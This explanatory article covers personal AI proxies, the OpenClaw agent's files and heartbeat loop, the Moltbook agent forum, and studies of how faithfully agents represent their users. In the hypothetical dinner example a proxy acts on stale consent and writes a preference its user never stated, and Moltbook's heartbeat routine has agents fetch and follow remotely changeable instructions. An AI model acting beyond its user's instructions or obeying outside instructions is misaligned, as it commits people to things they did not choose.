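# Social platforms where personal AI agents act for their users

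## What is a personal AI proxy, and how does it take part in a social platform?

A personal AI proxy is a software agent that speaks, makes choices or bargains on behalf of one identifiable person, its user. Proxies answer messages, arrange meetings, post on forums, negotiate with sellers and argue a position in group discussions, often while the user is asleep or busy. Since January 2026, large numbers of proxies have interacted on forums, matching services, marketplaces and deliberation sites, often with other proxies.

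Much of the argument about proxies concerns fidelity, meaning how closely a proxy's words, choices and results match what its user's own would have been. Proxies also affect third parties, such as a friend who receives a proxy's message, who did not help set up the proxy and may not know it exists. Researchers have studied proxies on live platforms, in experiments with real users, and in simulations with invented ones. Simulations are easy to repeat, but they include no real users who could look at the results and object.

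A proxy acts for one particular user, which distinguishes it from several similar systems. A character bot on a service such as Character.AI speaks as a celebrity or fictional figure and does not represent a user. Neither do the artificial followers on Social.AI. A writing aid that suggests replies or softens an email does serve one person, but that person still sends the message. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), a study of agents that imitate how people communicate at work, makes the same distinction, noting that with a writing aid "the user remains the communicator". A digital twin is a model that uses data about a person to predict that person's answers, for instance to a survey, and it becomes a proxy only when someone lets it act for the person. The same program can change category without any change to its code. For example, an email assistant that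 drafts replies is a writing aid, but it becomes a proxy when its user turns on automatic sending.

### Where the idea came from

Personal AI proxies predate the language models that now run them. Around 2000, the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California gave each user in a working organisation a software proxy called Friday. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes what Friday could do. If a user was running late, it could reschedule the meeting and inform the other Fridays, which told their own users. It could also answer an invitation to give a research talk, and bid for a role by indicating whether its user was able and willing to fill it. It contacted users through Palm VII handhelds and early internet phones.

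Microsoft researchers later built *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017), a scheduling assistant that broke common jobs into small steps, automated the steps it could and gave the rest to human workers. It sent unusual requests to a trained human assistant, and it arranged thousands of meetings in a year of real use. Most proxies of 2026 have no such assistant to fall back on, and a language model will answer an unusual request as readily as an ordinary one.

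A separate line of thought came from politics, where several scholars proposed software representatives because citizens have little time to study policy and legislatures pass thousands of laws. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposal through the "e-democracy" of Cabri and colleagues (2005) and Hilbert's "deliberationware" (2007) to Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" (2019). Hidalgo wanted to pair each citizen with a software twin, which counts as a proxy because it would take part in politics on the citizen's behalf.

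For years, software was too weak to test these schemes properly, until language models made it possible. By 2024, Gudiño and colleagues could use them to predict individuals' policy choices more accurately than political orientation did, and Leong and colleagues had built Dittos, embodied agents that attend meetings when their users cannot. Others proposed proxies for shareholder votes, or "agent advocates" that would owe loyalty to one person, much as a personal lawyer does. The deliberation site Habermolt tested agent representatives with current models. Most of these were research projects, but the program that brought proxies to ordinary people came from hobbyist software development.

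### One cycle of an OpenClaw proxy

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. By 30 January 2026 it had over 114,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). Version 2.0 followed at the end of August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, automation and security, among other things.

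The program is a scaffold around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. Claude and ChatGPT are built on such models. By itself, the model only returns text and retains nothing between calls. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The scaffold runs the commands in the model's output, then calls the model again with the results, until the task is finished.

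So whatever the model is to know about its user has to reach it as text. Much of that text sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. As OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains, the software builds this prompt for every run out of its own base instructions and some plain text files in the agent's workspace. These are the files that matter most for a proxy:

| File | What it holds | When the model sees it |
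|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | the agent's own character, name and tone | at the start of a session |
| USER.md | the user's preferences, relationships and current projects | at the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | lasting facts and decisions | at the start of a session |
| Dated daily notes | what happened each day | mostly when the model searches for them |
| HEARTBEAT.md | a checklist for timed wake-ups | when the heartbeat is on |

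The cycle starts with a profile. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's first-run script, the agent asked for the user's name and time zone, then discussed what mattered to the user and any boundaries. The current script, in OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping*, is mostly about the agent. The user names it, picks one of four avatars, and chooses between a minimal set of plugins and maximum convenience. The user's own file is filled in later. The old template for that file, in OpenClaw's *USER template*, had prompts for what annoys the user and what makes them laugh, and included a reminder that the agent was "learning about a person, not building a dossier". OpenClaw now asks for one-line directives that begin with words like Always, Never or Prefer, each with a date and a mark for whether it still applies. This format makes contradictions easier to catch, but much of what friends know about each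 other would be hard to write as a rule. Where several people share an installation, each may add a personal file, which OpenClaw's *User model* limits to 4,000 characters, or about 650 words.

Other designers build the profile differently. Anthis and colleagues' agents interview each person about the topic under discussion before speaking for them. Shang and colleagues' system infers a person's communication style from meeting transcripts and group chats, and lets the person inspect the evidence.

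The memory file is stored text about the user and past events that the agent reads before it acts. OpenClaw keeps this text in MEMORY.md and the daily notes, and has no hidden store beyond these files. The model writes notes as it works. According to OpenClaw's developers, a scheduled job called "dreaming" then scores the notes, partly by how often and in how many different searches they have come up, and promotes those that qualify into MEMORY.md. Because this favours notes that come up repeatedly, something the user mentioned once, such as a falling-out with a friend, may never reach MEMORY.md unless the model records it there directly.

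A heartbeat timer starts the agent when nobody has written to it. By default it fires every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and sends the model a short message telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and not "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgment, which the software normally discards. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an empty HEARTBEAT.md checklist cancels the run, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

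A social platform joins this cycle by adding its own instructions to the agent's checklist. To join Moltbook, the largest forum for such agents, a user sends the agent a link to a page of instructions. According to Willison, the agent then downloads the files, registers an account and sends back a claim link, and the user posts a tweet to confirm ownership. The agent also adds an entry to its HEARTBEAT.md file telling it to fetch and follow Moltbook's current instructions if four hours have passed since its last visit. According to the notes in Glama's *Moltbook*, these instructions cover checking private messages, reading the feed, considering a new post if a day has gone by, and voting or commenting. The user may have supplied only the link and the tweet. Moltbook wrote the routine and can change it at any time, because the agent fetches the current instructions on each visit.

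After reading the feed, the model outputs either a text reply or a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. To post a comment, the model requests a command that sends the comment to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs use the site. OpenClaw runs the command, returns the result to the model, and then saves the transcript, which is the last stage in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Before condensing a conversation that has grown too long, OpenClaw uses a silent extra turn to prompt the model to write anything important into the memory files, and later sessions start from those files.

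None of this text can force the model to do anything. OpenClaw's developers call the safety wording in the system prompt advisory, and they say memory can preserve the context of an approval but not enforce it. The model will probably follow a line such as "ask before accepting invitations". Hard limits have to come from settings outside the model, such as an approval gate that blocks a command until the user agrees.

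### Where a proxy has to guess

Suppose a user named Ruth asks her proxy to "find an evening next week for dinner with Owen," who also has a proxy. Even if every file loads correctly and neither model makes a technical mistake, Ruth's proxy still has to guess at six points.

1. **What counts as free.** Ruth's calendar is blank on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. Tuesday follows her longest working day and she leaves it blank on purpose, which she has never told anyone. The proxy offers Tuesday.
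2. **How much to tell.** Owen's proxy asks about Wednesday, when Ruth has a hospital appointment. The proxy can reply that she is busy or give the reason. Both are true, and she has left no instruction about what Owen may hear.
3. **What the request is for.** Tuesday turns out not to suit Owen, who can manage Thursday at nine, Friday at seven or lunch on Saturday. Lunch is fine if Ruth mainly wants to see Owen, and useless if she wants an evening out.
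4. **What she would give up.** Ruth has choir on Friday. The daily notes show that she skipped it twice last month, so perhaps it can move. Or perhaps she feels bad about having missed two.
5. **Whether to say yes.** Ruth wrote "find", and accepting is a further step that leaves Owen with a promise in her name. The memory file has a line from March saying that the proxy may accept dinner invitations. She wrote it for a week when she was travelling. Permission given in advance like this is delegated consent, and OpenClaw's developers advise recording when it expires. This note has no expiry.
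6. **What to write down.** The proxies settle on Thursday, and Ruth's proxy adds a directive to her profile: "Prefer Thursdays for dinner with friends." She never said so. Next month the model will read that line alongside the ones she did dictate.

Owen's proxy is also guessing about Owen, so the two proxies can agree on an evening that neither person wanted. Ruth's proxy could check every choice with her, but answering six questions about one dinner takes longer than texting Owen. A usable proxy therefore guesses the answers to most of these questions and leaves a few to its user, and the choice of which to leave matters a great deal.

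### Kinds of platform

The price of a wrong guess varies with what proxies do on a platform.

| Activity | What the proxy does | What a wrong guess can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | posts, comments and votes on a forum | the user appears to hold an opinion they do not hold |
| Introduce | screens strangers, or carries messages between friends | an unwanted meeting, or a good match lost |
| Trade | bargains, buys and sells | money |
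| Deliberate | argues for the user's view while a group drafts a decision | the group counts a view the user does not hold |

These activities overlap because a proxy that introduces two people usually has to talk first. A proxy also doesn't need a purpose-built site. Willison points to an OpenClaw agent that bought its user a car by negotiating with several dealers over email.

Platforms also differ in when they involve the user. Anthis and colleagues have the agent interview the user first, then enter the discussion without them. A proxy can also pause partway through to wait for approval, act first and report back while the user can still object, or never report to the user.

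This second sorting depends on each user's settings as much as on the platform, so two members of the same forum can fall into different classes. An OpenClaw user can require approval for commands, including the kind that posts to Moltbook, and is then asked during the proxy's activity. A user who has heartbeat reports sent to a messaging app hears about the activity afterward. OpenClaw leaves that delivery off by default, so the heartbeat runs without sending a report to the user's phone. Someone who claims an agent on Moltbook with a tweet, sets up no approval gate and leaves the heartbeat settings alone has agreed to the account beforehand, and must check Moltbook to learn what the proxy posts there.

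## What happened on Moltbook, the largest forum for personal agents?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its founder, the AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, had wanted his agent to do more than answer email. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Schlicht and the agent coded a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". The site works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, and other agents comment and vote. People may read everything, but under the site's rules only agents may post.

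*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and that the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Screenshots soon spread on other social media, showing agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and proposing a private language. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would overtake ours. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the site to science fiction, then called it a "dumpster fire". A cryptocurrency launched alongside Moltbook rose 1,800% in a day.

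### An open database, a puzzle and a sale

Schlicht said publicly that an AI had written all of the site's code for him. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found a key to the site's database on 31 January in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless when the database has rules about which rows a visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to everything, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained OpenAI access keys in plain text.

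Wiz showed that the key also allowed changes by using it to edit an existing post. Anyone else who found the key could have posted as any agent on the site, so nobody can now be sure who wrote any particular post from before the repair. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly discovered the same fault independently, and the news site 404 Media reported it. Moltbook closed the last security hole at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first made contact. The site also went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login token.

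Later in February, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is much easier for a language model than for a person. It is an arithmetic problem about lobsters, written in garbled text, that must be answered within a time limit. But a person can write a script that has a model solve the puzzle and then posts whatever the person likes, so a correct answer shows only that someone had access to a model, not who wrote the post.

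On 10 March Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. According to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), Schlicht and his business partner Ben Parr were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a spokesperson singled out their "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". A directory that lets one person's agent look up another's would be useful for messaging and commerce even if the forum faded.

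Moltbook still runs, but far fewer agents use it than at its launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, tracked the forum from its creation until 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. By early October, the remaining agents were writing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, and only a few tens of new agents a day began to post or comment.

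### How many agents, and how many people?

By 5 February, Moltbook's own counter had passed 1.6 million agents. The counter recorded registrations, which Moltbook did not limit, so a simple script could create any number of them. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million.

Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents in the database. That is an average of 88 agents per person, though almost nobody had close to that number. If the 1.5 million included Nagli's million agents, everyone else had about 30 each on average, and other people's scripts may have created many of the remaining agents.

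Far fewer agents ever posted or commented. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found about 39,500 accounts behind the posts it had collected up to 13 February. This is a minimum, because the collection was incomplete. It held 228,684 posts in total, whereas *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which merged ten public datasets, recorded more than 356,000 posts of a single kind on 9 February alone. De Marzo and colleagues also count agents that only commented, and found 184,909 agents over eight months. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), which used separate crawls of the site, had counted 181,585 by mid-June. The two totals suggest that the forum gained only about 3,300 agents that posted or commented in the almost four months after mid-June.

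| Count | As of (2026) | What it measures | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 17,000 | 31 January | people listed as holding an account | Wiz |
| 1.6 million | 5 February | registrations, including those made by scripts | Moltbook |
| at least 39,500 | 13 February | accounts that had published a post | 10a Labs |
| 2,895,874 | 6 June | registrations | Moltbook |
| 206,839 | 6 June | registrations that the site calls "human-verified" | Moltbook |
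| 30,076 | 15 June | accounts posting on a regular schedule, with ten or more posts or comments | Lai and colleagues |
| 184,909 | 6 October | accounts that had ever posted or commented | De Marzo and colleagues |

The "human-verified" figure probably counts agents that someone has claimed with a tweet. A claim ties an agent to a person, which matters for calling it a proxy, but doesn't show that the agent ever acted. The site listed more verified agents in June than had posted or commented by October, so thousands of people seem to have claimed an agent that then did neither.

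Much of the traffic was also token commands and spam rather than conversation. In the month that Feng and colleagues cover, 57% of all posts were commands for minting a token called mbc-20, each a short line of machine-readable code. About half of the comments that De Marzo and colleagues had stored were on 0.8% of posts, which spam bots had flooded. None of these counts measures how many people had one agent speaking for them. The closest is Wiz's figure of 17,000, which dates from the forum's fourth day.

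### Who was writing the posts?

A post can reach Moltbook in several ways, and the server receives much the same request in each case. A person can type the post and send it by hand, or tell an agent what to write. An agent can write it during a scheduled visit, using only its standing files and the feed. A simple script can also send prepared text without using a model.

People certainly used the first route. Wired reporter Reece Rogers posted by hand after copying the commands from the instructions for agents. The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets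 of bots".

Some researchers nevertheless accepted the site's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with "no human users in the interaction loop". Rogers's experiment shows that this is not always true. 10a Labs takes a middle position, which it calls delegated agency. In this view, people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics, and software carries them out. This is closer to how OpenClaw works, but it overstates how much of the text comes from users, because the agent writes many of its own memory notes and Moltbook supplies the routine for each visit.

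De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. That rules out people typing millions of comments by hand, but not using scripts to post them. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in his first dataset, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

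Li also made the most ambitious attempt to separate people from agents, using the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent's heartbeat should make it post at regular intervals, and a person stepping in should make the timing less regular. For each account, he calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. It is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and about 1 for posts that arrive at random. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, he classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. He left the remaining 29.9% undecided.

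Li's method can fail to recognize an agent that runs without human interference. The heartbeat decides when an agent wakes, but the model may then post nothing. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits scores 0.71, which puts it in the undecided group even though nobody interferes with it. Another agent might run on an office laptop and post once an hour from nine until four every day. The one-hour gaps between its posts and the 17-hour gap each night give it a score of about 1.76, so the method would put it firmly in the human-influenced group even though it is entirely automatic.

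*Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary causes of irregular timing, including laptops shutting down, replies to mentions, limits on requests and users running out of paid model time. It concludes that regular timing can prove automation, but irregular timing cannot prove a human author. *Form Without Function* (2026) provides an example of the latter in its analysis of posts and comments by the 100 busiest accounts that were still active late in the study. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but their typical gaps were under four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, and a language model could hardly compose replies at that speed either, so the account was probably sending prepared text in bulk.

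Li's second line of evidence was the shutdown. Moltbook had cancelled every login token, so he reasoned that agents with attentive users would come back first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours did have irregular timing. But every agent needed a new token, including those whose users never told them what to say, so a quick return shows only that a user was paying attention. Li also gives a conflicting account of the same days, in which agents on a heartbeat needed no manual repair and resumed before people did. The two accounts cannot both be right, yet Li treats the shutdown as the main validation of his method, since timing had no significant link to the promotional wording he searched for or to the profiles of the account holders.

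His best-known finding is that none of the six themes that made Moltbook famous (consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages and talk of "my human") began with an agent he classed as autonomous. For two of the six, though, he could not classify the first author by timing. The result for the other four could be due to chance, because only 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous, and four picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time.

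The origin of the "my human" theme is better documented. Moltbook suggested in its instructions that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so the platform chose the subject, rather than the user or the agent. Li found that posts matching the suggested themes received 4.9 times as many upvotes as the rest.

Better evidence is stored on users' own computers, in OpenClaw's saved transcripts. These would show whether the heartbeat or a message from the user started each run, and what the user wrote. If a few hundred volunteers shared their transcripts, researchers could compare them with the public posts and measure how often a timing test is right. Until then, it is safe to say that people faked some posts, scripts sent a great many, and agents running on timers sent a substantial number, but the proportions are unknown.

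### Do the agents behave like a human crowd?

The large studies mostly examine overall patterns and set aside the question of authorship. De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, removed threads flooded with spam, and compared the rest with published results on Reddit and Twitter. Much of the activity resembled what had been found on those platforms. Most posts drew little response while a few drew enormous ones. Attention also faded at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post receiving comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Discussions with more comments were broad rather than deep, with a median depth of only three levels of reply.

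Voting on Moltbook differed from voting on Reddit. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit but only about six times as many on Moltbook, where average upvotes grow as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, a ceiling on upvotes, the author's standing or contentious subjects could explain this. Downvotes were always an unlikely cause, since they made up only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes. None of the four explained the pattern, and its cause is still unknown.

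A feed that ranks popular posts first will concentrate attention on a few of them, whether people or agents are reading. Human-like curves therefore reveal a good deal about how forums work, but they don't show that the participants are human-like and are little evidence of whether an agent speaks for its user.

Feng and colleagues come closer to answering that question, because they compared what agents posted with how the agents described themselves. Their data cover 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February, of which 32,915 had a profile description of at least 50 characters. They used a language model to convert each description and post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. They also paired posts with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, and counted a pair as a match if its similarity reached a level that only 5% of these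 random pairs reached. By this test, 5.83% of posts matched their own agent's description, hardly more than the 5% of random pairs that matched. The share was somewhat higher for comments, at 11.03%.

Feng and colleagues then compared what each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post. Among 9,214 agents with enough material, 71% wrote posts that were less similar to their descriptions afterwards, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Agents with many upvotes in total also published around 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. The researchers interpret both results as a response to social reward.

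For that interpretation to hold, upvotes must affect later posts indirectly, because the models behind these agents do not learn directly from them. A score can affect later posts only if it reaches the model as text, for instance in a memory note, or if the user sees a post succeed and asks for more like it. The study cannot distinguish between these two routes.

It also has no comparison group of agents that went unrewarded, and there are more ordinary explanations for the drift. Agents often introduce themselves when they join, and an introduction resembles a profile. In an analysis that ignored upvotes, similarity also fell during the first week, from 0.509 to 0.476. The flood of mbc-20 commands on 9 February would have made later posts less similar to almost any agent's description, unless those commands were removed first. The evidence that profiles and posts match weakly is fairly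 convincing, but the claim that upvotes caused the drift is much less convincing.

### How users keep an agent from repeating itself

In September 2026 Lai and colleagues published a study in which they questioned users. They first measured how varied the posts were from the 30,076 agents that posted regularly. On their scale, two identical texts are 0 apart and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. A typical Reddit user's posts within one week averaged 0.79 apart, compared with 0.49 for a comparable Moltbook agent. Agents also resembled one another more than Reddit users did. The average distance to their nearest neighbours was 0.32 for agents and 0.50 for Reddit users.

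Individual agents became more repetitive by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. Their drift towards resembling other agents was much smaller and less certain. So most of the resemblance between agents was there from the start, as expected from homogenisation, the tendency of agents for different users to say similar things because their models share the same defaults. Moltbook's shared instructions probably contributed too.

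About one in eight agents stayed distinctive, ranking in the top fifth both for variety in their own posts and for how much they differed from other agents. The researchers interviewed 11 users, some with unusually original agents and some with typical ones, and surveyed 53 more whose agents stood out.

The material these users gave their agents seemed to matter more than how often they intervened. One said that long conversations about books and culture had given his agent "a library card". Another started his agent on food affordability, then widened its subject to finance after noticing that it was always replying to the same things. A third, whose agent drew on theology and slug biology, advised others to "feed it something that is not about AI".

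In the survey, 94% of users had changed their agent's setup, whether or not its posts were varied. Among users of the more varied agents, 39% had most recently changed the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the others. The others' most recent change was more often to stored memory. This pattern makes sense, since an agent that rereads its own notes before every visit always has old subjects to draw on.

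The groups are small and the researchers made many comparisons, so a few differences of this size could be due to chance. They also chose the interviewees by how original their agents already were, and cannot show that the feeding caused the originality. All 11 interviewees were men, and most worked in technology. Moltbook doesn't record whether a user drafted or edited a post, so users may have written posts for some of the liveliest agents.

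### Did the agents represent anyone?

Judging an agent's fidelity requires a view or wish from its user to compare its posts with. Many Moltbook users never supplied one. Lai and colleagues interviewed one man who wanted to see what his agent would do "when I'm not involved" and another who said of his, "it doesn't serve me". Their agents were closer to experiments than to representatives. Neither man had a view he wanted his agent to deliver, so it makes little sense to ask whether the posts were faithful to one.

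Other users had given their agents a job. One used his to promote his professional platform and hardly minded what it wrote, provided that its posts won approval and weren't marked as spam. When asked about the arrangement, his agent replied, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". The agent represented him in a limited but ordinary way, as a publicist would. Another user had connected his agent to a system for analysing investments. He valued the agent for raising arguments he had not considered, which did not require it to speak for him.

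The mismatch Feng and colleagues found does not show whether agents write what their users think, because a profile usually describes the agent's invented character. Whether an agent stays in character does not determine whether its user would agree with its posts. Comparing each agent with its own user is a more direct test. Votes are even less informative than posts about what users would prefer, because more than 99% of them are upvotes.

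Moltbook displayed the Twitter handle of the person who had claimed each agent, so readers could attach a real name to whatever the agent wrote. Readers of the agent that began by posting about food affordability would have learned something true about its user, because the subject came from the user's volunteer work. But Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that an agent instructed only to post something will produce what looks like a Reddit comment with AI tropes attached. Such a post would mostly reflect the model's habits, even if readers took it for the named person's opinion.

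## How closely does a proxy resemble the person it stands for?

Suppose the residents of a street are deciding whether to close it to cars. Ruth opposes the closure and sends her proxy to the discussion. The proxy might write as she does, down to the missing capital letters, but vote for the closure. It might vote against the closure, but write in polished paragraphs that no neighbour would take for hers. Or it might vote as she would have, but argue so weakly that two neighbours Ruth would have persuaded vote for the closure, and it passes.

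Fidelity can mean sounding like the user, giving the user's answers, or producing the collective outcome that the user would have produced. How much each matters depends on the platform. Sounding like the user doesn't matter in a secret ballot. Moltbook doesn't involve collective decisions, so a proxy there mainly affects what readers think of its user.

### Judging a representative by its results

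The obvious test of a faithful proxy is whether, in any situation, it would make each possible remark with the same probability as the person. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) calls this test both "too strong" and "too weak". It is too strong because much of what people say has no effect on the decision, so a proxy that phrases things differently may still represent someone well. It is too weak because discussions have several rounds, and a slightly altered remark can draw a different reply, which draws a different answer in turn. The second objection would not apply to an exact copy, which would always lead to the same outcomes, but it applies to every real proxy because all of them are imperfect copies.

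Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare what happens when people take part themselves with what happens when proxies replace some or all of them. In slightly simplified notation, their measure is:

D(π, π′) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)] )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | how the participants behave in person, as the probability of each remark in each situation |
| π′ | how the group behaves when proxies replace one or more participants |
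| τ | the decision procedure, such as a voting rule or a mediator who drafts a joint statement |
| ω, ω′ | the outcomes that the procedure produces from π and from π′ |
| Q | a way of scoring an outcome, with one number for each participant |
| E | the average over many runs, since neither people nor models always say the same thing |
| L | the size of the difference between the two sets of scores |
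| max | the worst case among all the procedures and scorings under consideration |
| D | the resulting gap between acting in person and acting by proxy |

In Ruth's case, Q could be 1 if her street stays open and 0 if it closes. If the street would stay open 70% of the time with Ruth there and 50% of the time with her proxy in her place, the gap in her average score is 0.2. The researchers call D "representativity", although a higher value means worse representation.

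Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for people in group discussions, using records of 1,662 online debates on political questions among groups of three to five people in the UK. In each debate, participants wrote their opinions, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write a participant's criticism from that person's opinion and the draft. They then reran the revision with the models' criticisms and used another model to predict how much the participants would agree with the new statement. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all with models trained on this task, but fell markedly with models that lacked this training.

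Replacing one person's criticism made much less difference than replacing everyone's, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. A proxy can therefore pass this test by having no influence. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model produced a criticism with the same worry, but the smaller one produced unreserved approval of the draft. If the mediator ignores lone dissenters, the formula rates both models as representing this participant equally well, and the participant would probably disagree. The researchers did not ask participants whether the models represented them, though they regard human endorsement as the firmest test of a representative. They intended their models for simulating decision procedures and do not propose that proxies replace people in real decisions.

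### Why the kind of error matters

Proxies will sometimes misread their users, and whether this changes a collective decision depends on which users they misread. Suppose 101 people all vote by proxy between options A and B, with 55 favouring A and 46 favouring B. A needs 51 votes to win.

Suppose first that every proxy has an independent 10% chance of voting the wrong way. A can expect 55 × 0.9 = 49.5 votes from its own supporters and 46 × 0.1 = 4.6 from B supporters whose proxies vote wrongly, for a total of 54.1. The actual total will vary, but A wins about 88% of the time.

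If instead proxies for B's supporters always vote correctly, but each proxy for an A supporter has a 10% chance of voting for B, A gets 49.5 votes on average and wins about 35% of the time. These proxies make about half as many mistakes (5.5 on average, compared with 10.1), yet B usually wins even though most people oppose it.

Adding voters would not help, because with a hundred times as many people in the same proportions, A would almost certainly win in the first case and almost certainly lose in the second. Readers therefore can't tell much from an overall figure such as "95% accurate" about whether proxies would reach the right decision without knowing whose views the proxies get wrong.

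Language models make one-sided errors. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of survey questions. One test question described a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did, so nearly all the errors ran in the same direction. About 45% of the people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. In both cases, a large minority of people had proxies that mostly took the opposite position.

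### Do agents on Moltbook take after their users?

Moltbook links agents to their users' Twitter accounts, so researchers can compare how the two write. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 pairs in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*. They collected the agents' 44,588 posts from the forum's first week and up to ten recent tweets from each user, excluding the tweets in which users claimed their agents.

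They measured 43 features of each person's and each agent's text, many by counting words. The crypto score, for instance, is the number of words such as "bitcoin" per 1,000 words. For each feature, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the agents fall in the same order as their users and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Group of features | Features with a statistically significant match | Median correlation | Strongest significant match |
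|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 5 of 6 | 0.101 | cryptocurrency, 0.166 |
| Values | 6 of 7 | 0.043 | political leaning, 0.061 |
| Emotion | 10 of 12 | 0.064 | negative wording, 0.153 |
| Style | 16 of 18 | 0.077 | use of capital letters, 0.174 |
| All | 37 of 43 | 0.067 | use of capital letters, 0.174 |

The resemblance is real but weak. When the researchers shuffled the user-agent pairs 10,000 times, the same 37 features stood out from the shuffled results, so the matches do not come merely from everyone on Moltbook discussing similar things. But the users' ranking on capital letters, the strongest match, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the agents' ranking. For the median feature, it accounts for under half a percent.

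Some of this weakness comes from limited data. Half of the agents had posted at most twice, and ten tweets are a poor sample of anyone's writing, so the true resemblance is probably stronger. Luo and colleagues also say that one person's style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15. But the study they cite for this range examined how film characters adapt to each other's style in dialogue, so it is a doubtful basis for comparison.

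Agents matched their users least on values. Users' and agents' political leanings had a correlation of 0.676 among pairs in which both took a clear position, but only 29 of the 10,659 pairs met that condition.

Luo and colleagues then asked how the resemblance arises. Among the roughly half of agents that had no public bio, 33 of the 37 matches remained, and the median correlation was slightly higher, at 0.074. Pairs that matched well on one group of features also tended to match on the others. They conclude that the resemblance most likely comes from everyday use, as an agent gradually picks up its user's concerns and phrasing from conversations and files.

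That is plausible, but the test on agents without a bio is weaker than it looks. The bio is a public summary of the agent's setup, which the agent writes when it registers. An agent without one can still have a detailed SOUL.md or USER.md, which outsiders cannot see, and a single page of instructions could set its subjects, tone and values together. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

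Some users may also have written their agents' posts themselves. When the researchers removed 2,142 agents that posted at irregular intervals, 32 of the 37 matches remained. But an agent with two posts has only one interval, so this filter cannot detect human-written posts from the least active accounts. The study also assumes that people could not write posts on Moltbook, although a Wired reporter did. And because the tweets were each user's latest as of 7 February, some may date from after the agent joined. If users tweeted about what their agents did that week, their tweets would have come to resemble the agents' posts, rather than the reverse.

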